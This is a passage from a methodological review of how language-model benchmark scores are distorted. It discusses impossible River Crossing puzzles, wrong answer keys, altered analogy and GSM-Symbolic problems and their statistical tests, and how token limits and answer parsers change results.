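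The revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In an appendix that answers critics, Shojaee and colleagues explain that with six or more pairs the "optimal boat capacity" becomes four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This is an odd way to put it, because four is the smallest capacity that works at all, and they never say outright in the appendix that the removed puzzles were impossible.

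Their other, stronger reply is that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle takes only 11 crossings. Excluding the impossible puzzles removes some zero scores but leaves those failures in place.

### A hundred pairs

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Apple's prompts with minor changes and only puzzles that have solutions. They varied the number of pairs from two to 100 and the boat's capacity from two to four, with ten attempts at each combination. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where it used the most tokens and succeeded least often.

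| Pairs | Places in boat | Fewest crossings | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | little difficulty |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | hard |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | hardest |
| 6 or more | 3 | no solution | not tested |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | little difficulty |

The 100-pair result proves less than the remarkably strong reasoning that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues see in it, because the solution is a loop, and a model that has found the loop only has to keep count. Pairs 1 and 2 cross, and pair 1 brings the boat back. Pair 1 then does the same with pair 3, and so on. No actor ever leaves their agent's side, so the safety rule is never broken. Each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. After 98 round trips only two pairs remain, and they cross together, which makes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. Spahn and Zeilberger give the general formula as 2*n* − 3 for *n* pairs.

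The result shows that a list of about 200 moves is not in itself too long for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though a full solution names 592 passengers and one wrong name can spoil it. Yet the same model consistently failed the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, even when it could answer a few moves at a time. So the difficulty of working out each move must matter as well.

The five-pair puzzle is a better test of planning. It needs only 11 crossings, but both limits in the impossibility argument have to be met exactly. The middle of any solution must therefore follow one sequence, in which three actors are alone on the far bank, three agents join them, one pair returns, and the three agents now on the near bank cross together. If people of the same kind are interchangeable, Spahn and Zeilberger count 25 shortest solutions to this puzzle, compared with 361 for each puzzle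 with seven or more pairs and a four-person boat.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to a shortage of solutions, and compare the five-pair puzzle to the boundary regions that are hard for ordinary search programs. They then describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, with more room for solutions, although those puzzles have no solution by the rule in their own paper. The larger puzzles that their model solved all had a boat for four.

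The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among solvable puzzles. The shortest solution gets shorter between three pairs and four because the boat gets bigger, although Shojaee and colleagues describe solution length as growing almost linearly with the number of pairs. A graph of accuracy against the number of pairs mixes the effect of adding pairs with the effect of enlarging the boat.

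### What survives at three pairs

The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. The token limit and the accumulation of small errors cannot easily explain failure on such a short solution, especially since Shojaee and colleagues found first mistakes as early as the fourth crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle even though it was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves.

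Spahn and Zeilberger list just four shortest solutions, though, again treating people of the same kind as interchangeable. These differ only in who makes the first trip and who fetches the last passenger. In all four, two pairs are on the far bank after five crossings, and then a complete pair has to come back. A solver that always prefers to have more people across will get stuck at that point.

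Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles during training. That is a poor explanation for why models fail with three pairs and a two-person boat, the classic form of the puzzle. Efimova notes that AI researchers have used it to illustrate their methods since the early 1960s. The models may not have recognised it with actors and agents in place of husbands and wives, but nobody in this dispute has tested that.

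An ambiguity in the rules could also have lowered the models' scores, but it probably didn't cause the mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues mention. If a passenger who stays in the boat doesn't count as being with the people on the bank, three pairs can cross in nine trips. Apple's simulator counts passengers in the boat as being on the bank where it has landed, so it would reject the usual nine-trip solution at the second crossing, whereas the earliest mistakes they mention come at the fourth.

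The best evidence for Apple's side is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on an even smaller puzzle, with two pairs. Apple's prompt includes a sample answer to show the format, and the sample happens to be a correct solution for two pairs. The model considered the sample's opening, in which one pair crosses and the agent returns, but rejected it. Its stated reason was that this exposed the other actor to a rival agent, but that actor's own agent was on the same bank. Later the model used the mirror image of this opening, made an illegal move on the next trip by leaving an actor on the far bank with the other agent and without their own, and declared the result correct.

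Here the puzzle was solvable in five moves, and the prompt included the solution. The model still reported violations that didn't exist and missed a real one. Shojaee and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. People make checking errors too, and the paper's note marking the missed violation puts it on the wrong bank.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with any of the River Crossing puzzles that used a boat for two, which can only have two or three pairs. In later tests by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing as the difficulty rose, while the other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed from the second level. But Utsho and colleagues don't state the number of pairs or the boat size at each level, so readers can't check that every level was solvable.

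### Faults that are harder to see

Proving that a puzzle is impossible is easy once someone thinks to check. Other faults in these puzzle tests are smaller, and some raise the model's score.

For Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle in Apple's study, Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the grader accepted any sequence that reached the goal. Finding a reasonably short solution is quick with the right method, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. A model that followed the instruction would have worked on a harder problem than the one it was graded on. The prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves. Lawsen did not test whether the wording made any difference.

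Another fault may have affected Apple's evidence that reasoning models keep working after finding the answer. In one example from Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi immediately, then repeats the solution six times. But the model quotes the goal position from its prompt with the larger disk's number missing, writes that there seems to be a typo, and returns to the apparent typo more than once. If the quotation is accurate, at least some of the repetition was a sensible response to a garbled question.

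Graders can also accept wrong answers. In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The checking program that Utsho and colleagues describe requires only that the jumped square is occupied, so it would let a red piece jump over another red piece. They don't report whether any illegal solutions passed.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, avoided the impossible-puzzle problem by running a search program on every item and storing a shortest solution. They trained two small language models on the same four kinds of puzzle that Apple used. Both scored zero on River Crossing, which shows that a model can fail every item even when all of them are solvable, but is weak evidence about the far larger models in the dispute. Their best result on Checker Jumping was 1.11% on held-out puzzles of the sizes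 used in training, and all of it came from items in which the starting position was already the goal. Even that score overstated the models' ability, because they solved no Checker Jumping puzzle that required a move.

### What a wrong key does to the scores

When a benchmark grades against a wrong answer key, a correct answer fails, as every answer did on Apple's six-pair puzzles, but a wrong answer can also pass.

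Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that always gives the true answer scores 950, or 95%. In general, if the key is wrong on a fraction *e* of the questions, that model scores 1 − *e*, and better models can't raise that figure.

The effect is small for weak models. One that answers 300 of the 950 sound questions correctly fails 700 questions, and wrong keys cause only 50 of those failures. For models near the top, wrong keys cause most of the failures. If one model misses 10 of the sound questions, another misses 30, and neither happens to match a wrong key, they score 94% and 92%. The weaker model makes three times as many mistakes but has only a third more failures, 80 against 60. Anyone who reads the better model's 60 failures to find out what it can't do will spend most of the time on questions it got right.

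Wrong keys can even put a worse model ahead of a perfect one. Suppose a model misses 40 of the sound questions but reproduces 45 of the 50 wrong answers, perhaps because the test and its key were in its training data. It scores 910 + 45 = 955, which beats the perfect model's 950. A score above 1 − *e* is therefore suspicious, but we can only recognize one if someone has measured *e*.

To measure the effect of wrong answer keys on scores, an auditor needs to check both the questions that strong models fail and a random sample of the questions they pass. Rechecking the failures is the easiest way to find wrong keys, but it finds only those that mark correct answers wrong. It misses keys that mark wrong answers correct, because those questions look like successes. Correcting only the failures can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

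## Altered problems: letter-string analogies and GSM-Symbolic

A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers during training can score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. Researchers often check for this by altering the problems without changing the steps to the solution. For example, they change the names and numbers in a word problem or reorder the alphabet in a letter puzzle. If a model was remembering answers instead of working them out, it should do worse on the altered problems. Otherwise, it should do about as well as before.

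The reverse inference, from a fall in accuracy to memorization, is less secure. It holds only if the altered version makes no new demands. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of the original questions and solves any other question with probability a. It scores r + (1 − r)a on the originals. On the altered versions, recall doesn't help and the model may face a new demand, which it meets with probability d, so it scores ad. If r = 0.6, a = 0.75 and d = 1, the scores are 90% and 75%. But a model that recalls no answers (r = 0), with a = 0.9 and d = 5/6, gets the same two scores.

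Researchers usually check whether altering a problem has added new demands by giving people both the original and the altered version. If people do equally well on both, the alteration hasn't made the problem harder for them. It may still have made it harder for a language model, and much of a long dispute about analogies is about that possibility.

### Letter strings and a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most kinds of problem. It also did well on digit matrices, grids of numbers with one entry missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that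 GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix results with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. But they used the original matrices, so their replication can't show whether the model had seen similar problems before.

In *Response*, a reply to the original paper, Hodel and West (2023) pointed out that many web pages discuss letter-string problems. They shuffled the alphabet, printing the new order in the prompt, and increased the step between letters from one place to two. Their shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z t.

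Suppose q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become? In this reordered alphabet, g follows v and m follows g, so the rule replaces the last letter with the one two places later. The letter t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

Hodel and West used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving its last letter forward, moving its first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing a wrong letter, and sorting. GPT-3 attempted 50 problems of each kind. With the shuffled alphabet and the longer step, it got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, the only two kinds that don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

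Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell, and it fell most with symbols. The difference between people and models was less clear on harder problems. With three complications added, such as doubled letters or reversed order, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and neither score changed much from one alphabet to another.

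### Does the shuffled alphabet also test counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that the shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. To solve the item above, a model has to find v and m in a list of 26 letters, work out that they are two places apart, and count two places on from f. Language models were known to count badly, and they hardly need to count when the alphabet is in its ordinary order.

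To test this explanation, they let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 mostly used it to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. On the item above, it found v at position 15 and m at position 17, counting from zero, then went from f at position 6 to position 8 and answered k w b t. With code, it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. These scores did not differ significantly from those of 196 people recruited online. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse. A newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have simply memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

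The errors support the counting explanation too. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it wrongly treated the step as one and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

But the two conditions differed in more than GPT-4's ability to count. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only its answer. With code, it could write out its working at length, and Webb and colleagues asked again whenever it declined to answer. Written working often raises scores by itself, so counting alone may not explain the improvement. A better control would have let GPT-4 write out its working without code, or printed each letter's position in the prompt.

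The code also turned an unfamiliar problem about letters into a familiar one about whole numbers, in which 15 becomes 17 and 6 becomes 8. A critic can say that GPT-4 succeeded because the translated problem resembled its training data. A defender can reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 itself chose the translation.

Grading also affects the scores, because an analogy may have more than one defensible answer. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example equally well and gives h a q r j, but that answer counts as wrong. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 70 out of 120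 to 93, though accepting such answers from people would raise their scores too.

Two results in Lewis and Mitchell's paper, which came out after the reply, are evidence against the view that counting explains all the failures. They asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the models were generally right. The simplest problems require a step of only one, so a model that can do this should not lose its place in the alphabet. It might still fail when it has to work out the rule at the same time and can't write anything down. Hodel and West ran a similar check, but their threshold was low, because they considered GPT-3 able to handle the change if it kept 30% of its original accuracy.

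The other result is from digit matrices, which don't require counting along a list. In the original test, the missing number was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could read the format well enough to name the position of the gap in nine out of nine trials. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

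This is good evidence that GPT-4's success depended on the layout, but it may not show a lack of analogical reasoning. When the gap comes last, a model can solve the matrix by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the gap comes earlier, the model has to use numbers that appear after it, and Lewis and Mitchell prompted GPT-4 to answer as briefly as possible. A person can see the whole grid at once. The human control therefore can't establish whether GPT-4 lacks analogical reasoning, because, as Hodel and West themselves argue, tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model.

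These experiments tested models from 2022 to early 2024, none of which were reasoning models. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026, first version 2024) compares models with children and concludes that the models it tested still struggled to transfer analogies robustly. The remaining disagreement is over how much help a fair test should allow.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

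Altered arithmetic problems have an advantage over letter strings because each has one right answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, into templates. In one question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and the rest bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. The researchers filled each template in 50 ways, making 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They rechecked by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, which should catch some wrong answer keys.

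They tested 25 models, each of which saw eight worked examples before every question. On average, 22 of the 25 did worse on the new versions than on the original 100 questions. In another variant, the team added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
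| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead copying steps they had seen in training. They noted that changing only the names hurt performance little, while changing the numbers hurt it more. Either memorisation or harder arithmetic could explain this difference. A remembered answer is still right when only the names change but wrong when the numbers change, and the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

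The team also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A second price drop, to $0.30 after 25 minutes, lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. With two extra clauses like these, Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%. The strongest model, o1-preview, did not fall, scoring 94.0%. Longer questions require more calculation and planning, so a model has more chances to make errors even if it understands every clause.

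### Which drops exceed chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, asked how much a score on 100 questions would vary by luck. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of the originals correctly. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a score. For an observed rate p on n questions, the 95% interval is

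(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the middle of the interval is 0.899/1.038 = 0.866, and the distance to each end is 0.0665/1.038 = 0.064. The interval runs from 80.2% to 93.0%. Phi-3.5-mini's average on the new versions, 82.1%, is inside it, so the drop of 5.9 points could be due to chance. For Phi-2, the interval is 43.3% to 62.5%, and its average on the new versions, 41.4%, is below it.

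Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's scores on the original and new versions, using a significance test based on similar assumptions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Across all 25 models, the researchers found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of those four significant changes, including the only improvement, may not be real. According to the published scores, the base version of Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, and the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 61.0% to 74.6%. But each base model has the same average and spread on the new questions as its instruction-tuned counterpart, although the two scored quite differently on the original questions. In each pair, somebody probably copied one model's results into the other's row.

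Mirzadeh and colleagues had found nearly all the drops significant with a different test. They treated the score on the original questions as exact and tested whether the average score on the 50 new sets differed from it. That average has a very small standard error, so almost any gap counts as significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap is about 12 standard errors. In a revised version of their paper, they concede that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

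Neither approach quite fits the design. The original questions are one filling of the templates, so the natural comparison is with the other 50 fillings. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on those had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its original score was 1.7 standard deviations above their average, which is borderline. The gap was 2.6 standard deviations for Gemma 2 9B, which would be unusual by chance, and almost zero for GPT-4o. Ivanova and colleagues' test misses some of these cases because it doesn't account for both scores coming from the same 100 templates. They had no question-by-question results, and say that modeling each template would be more reasonable.

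Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, built such a model, with a separate difficulty level for each template, and used it to analyze reruns of 20 of the open language models. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20, without correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about one such change. The base version of Gemma 7B was not among the eight, and Llama 3 8B did worse on the new questions. Both findings are consistent with a copying error in the original results.

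Mirzadeh and colleagues' better defence, which does not depend on averages, is that anyone who truly understands a school problem should solve it again when only the names change, and so should show almost no variation. Gemma 2 9B solved some originals but failed their renamed versions, which is fair evidence that it was unreliable, though people make slips too. The spread in its scores between the new sets, which they found striking, is less informative. A model with a 79.1% chance of getting each question right would show a standard deviation of 4.1 points on sets of 100, and Gemma 2 9B's was only 3.0.

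### Were the new numbers harder?

The template for the toy question allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls. The original had 62 toys and 14 balls, so the template can't produce it. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made addition mistakes as numbers grew, and used this to estimate each model's chance of getting all three of the question's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is only one of a hundred templates, but it shows that changing the numbers also changed the difficulty.

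Apple's team replied that models handle numbers of this size well. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference grows over several steps, but if a typical question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls only from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop.

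Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the original and new questions and confirmed that the new numbers tend to be larger. The shift is modest, as the share of numbers below any given value differs by at most 12 percentage points between the two sets. After they adjusted for this shift, the decline was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight affected models.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompts to find out why the models had declined, and proposed different causes for different models. Phi-2's decline was no longer statistically significant when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic errors had caused it. Gemma 2B's was no longer significant when the examples listed the known quantities under one heading and the target under another, perhaps because the list helped it keep track of what each number referred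 to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, declined only with the original prompt and were little affected by larger numbers. The only explanation they could offer for those two cases was reliance on learned patterns. They present all these explanations as hypotheses, and a decline that loses statistical significance under a new prompt may still be there.

### Why smaller models suffer more

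All the models in that reanalysis had fewer than 30 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) give a reason to expect that extra task demands affect smaller models most. Young children who understand a question may still fail to answer it because their memory or attention is limited, and older children cope better with these demands. Hu and Frank looked for the same pattern in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

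One of their tests used the digit matrices from the original analogy study. In the demanding version, a model had to write the missing digits. In the easier version, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answers. Both versions depend on the same predictions inside the model, but a model can rank the right answer above the listed alternatives and still write something else. Models generally did better in the easier version, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The same happened with the grammar test described earlier and with word prediction, where the demanding version added a question about which word was likely to come next. Early in training, one model also showed its ability at analogies sooner in the easier version than in the demanding one.

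The pattern did not hold in one family of models, Pythia, where the gap stayed fairly flat. The gap also had no significant link with model size on trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so what does the coat cost? The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. Larger models had a stronger bias toward the tempting answer on these questions.

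Guessing may account for part of the gap. A model that guesses at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a short list but will almost never write it without one, so the easier version inflates the weakest models' scores most. The word-prediction result avoids this problem because it compares the probability of one correct word under two prompts, without a list of options.

If Hu and Frank are right, a test with heavy extra demands will exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models. The GSM-Symbolic results are at least consistent with this. New names and numbers lowered Phi-2's score by more than 11 points but barely changed GPT-4o's.

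### Irrelevant clauses

Apple's team added irrelevant clauses to some questions. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on those questions than on the originals, a drop that luck and larger numbers can't explain. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

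That answer is wrong because small kiwis still count toward Oliver's total, but one can defend it. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a reader who assumes the writer is being helpful will look for a use for the five small kiwis. The model also had no way to ask what the writer meant.

This defence works better for some examples than for others. One question asks for the total cost of a shopper's items at current prices, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is a plain mistake because the listed prices are already current. Another question asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The donation is worded as a condition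 of the question, so a careful person might also leave those items out.

Apple's team tried to teach the models to ignore irrelevant clauses by showing them eight worked examples that each contained one. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A solver that had only misjudged the writer's intentions should have learned from the examples, so that defence looks weak for these two small models.

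*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Opus 4.6 write new ones. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. The testers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only the 117 questions that passed. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no fall.

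The filter removed clauses such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". That clause plausibly changes the score, so a model that uses it is interpreting the problem correctly. The clauses it kept included one offering a bulk discount on purchases larger than the one in the question. Ignoring that clause still takes reasoning, because the model must compare the size of the purchase with the minimum for the discount.

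Progress since 2024 can't explain the result, because GPT-4o, which had fallen to 63.1% on Apple's questions, also did well on the filtered ones. The choice of clauses must therefore matter a great deal. But the filter may have favoured the models. A language model judged which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have rejected those that tend to mislead language models, including some that a person would dismiss at once. When Opus 4.6 was the judge, it agreed with GPT-5.5 only moderately better than chance, and one judge kept 36% of the questions while the other kept 12%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero under either judge, though 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points. Neither Apple's team nor the testers in 2026 gave their questions to people, whose answers would show which clauses a careful reader ignores.

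## Output limits, answer formats and parsers

The tests in the last section changed the problems, but a score can also change when the model and the problem stay the same. A model can reason correctly and still score zero because it runs out of tokens before giving an answer, or because the parser doesn't recognize the form of its answer. The required format may also leave the model no room to work through the problem, or the harness may drop part of the question before the model sees it.

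### Running out of tokens

Because the answer usually comes last, it is what truncation tends to remove. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Verma ran all 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K's test set at several budgets and changed nothing else:

| Token budget | Responses cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
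| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Verma also compared token budgets question by question. On 512 of the questions, raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 results and harmed none. On the full set, raising it again to 4,096 changed seven answers but corrected none. The average response grew by only three tokens, because nearly all responses had finished within 1,024 tokens.

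A truncated response can still be marked correct. At 256 tokens only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct, so at least a tenth of all responses were truncated but marked correct. Most of these had presumably already stated the answer. *AI4Fire* (2026), a benchmark of wildfire tasks, shows how much the position of the answer matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 16 tokens of the 1,536-token limit in 106 responses. In 45 of them it had already filled in its answer, so the limit did no harm. In the other 61 it never reached the required "ANSWER" line, and a fallback parser found a correct answer in only three.

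Output limits are most likely to cut off reasoning models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked 11 models to return the structure of a prompt as JSON, a strict text format of labelled fields that other programs can read. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, eight models ran out of tokens and returned invalid JSON. With 8,000, all eight returned valid JSON. Nine of the 11 models wrote reasoning, and the eight that failed were all among them. Sarkar used one prompt and one attempt at each limit, and valid JSON can still contain a wrong answer, so the test shows only that these models could return the required format.

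Sarkar ran this version of the study to investigate a mistake in an earlier one, which had called models from DeepSeek and Zhipu "structurally inaccessible" because calls to them failed. Sarkar withdrew that finding after noticing that the harness timed out on any reply that took over 60 seconds. The time limit is the most likely cause of the failures, but Sarkar can't confirm this because the provider has since retired the models.

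A comparison can be unfair even when every model has the same token limit, because hidden reasoning counts towards the limit for some models but not for others. In a trial run for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which set models a graduate economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning counted, and it hit an 8,000-token limit on three of six calls. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent's reasoning didn't count, so it finished even when it wrote more than 20,000 tokens.

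A similar difference in output limits probably affects a comparison in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason in fewer tokens and compared them with much larger ones. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10% and averaged 2,020 tokens. A Kimi model and a Qwen model scored zero and averaged exactly 2,048, so a limit at that length evidently stopped all their responses. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, averaged 9,361 tokens. The small models could write up to 8,192, and the best two, which both scored 33.3%, averaged 2,253 and 3,276. It is reasonable to test what a model can do in 2,000 tokens, but the low scores are weak evidence of how much mathematics the larger models can do.

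A model that runs out of tokens can also give a wrong answer instead of leaving a blank. In *Less Is More* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had to label mathematics problems true or false. The prompt made "true" the provisional answer and then had the model look for a counterexample. With 2,048 tokens, Gemma ran out during the search, answered "true" every time and scored 50%. With 8,192 tokens, it scored 85%. Someone who saw only the lower score and the identical answers could easily conclude that the model was guessing.

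### What the parser misses

Even when a response is complete, its score can depend on how the parser extracts the answer. Verma applied three parsing rules to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave a lower score, 87.87%, because some responses had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave only 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

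A small choice in the parser can also distort a comparison of prompts. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight ways of prompting models on multiple-choice questions and asked for every answer in JSON. One of the eight has the model write and solve practice questions first, and the model often gives the practice answers in JSON too. The parser graded the last JSON object in each response. Grading the first, which was often a practice answer, changed that method's score by more than 30 points and no other method's by more than 0.2.

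Some harnesses compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters as its next token, instead of parsing a written answer. Verma tested both methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answer and 21.1%, about the level of guessing, when the harness compared letter probabilities. The harness had put the questions in a chat format, in which the model doesn't reliably begin its reply with the letter. The same switch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so there is no standard correction.

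Mathematical answers are especially hard to parse, because 18, $18 and 18.0 may all be the same answer. In July 2024 the user invalid-access pointed out, in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72 on the hard mathematics questions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Another reader suspected a parsing error. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, later called its mathematics evaluation broken in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). It used Math-Verify, a program designed to check mathematical answers more reliably, to rescore all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard. For more than half a year, then, low mathematics scores there may have reflected faulty scoring rather than weak reasoning.

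Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, can tie a model's output format to one prompt. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of real product and policy changes by choosing from five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment and mitigate. On 11 of the cases, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 0% with a general prompt and 73% (eight out of 11) with the finished product's prompt. With the general prompt, the models tested gave labels such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which the parser rejected. A more forgiving parser could read "delay_release" as "delay", but "rollback" matches none of the five actions, so the prompt was partly at fault for not making the choices clear.

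Eleven cases are very few, but Khedar and colleagues also ran a test on all 50. Adding definitions of the five actions and advice against hedging to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 46% to 80% and GPT-5.2's from 38% to 66%.

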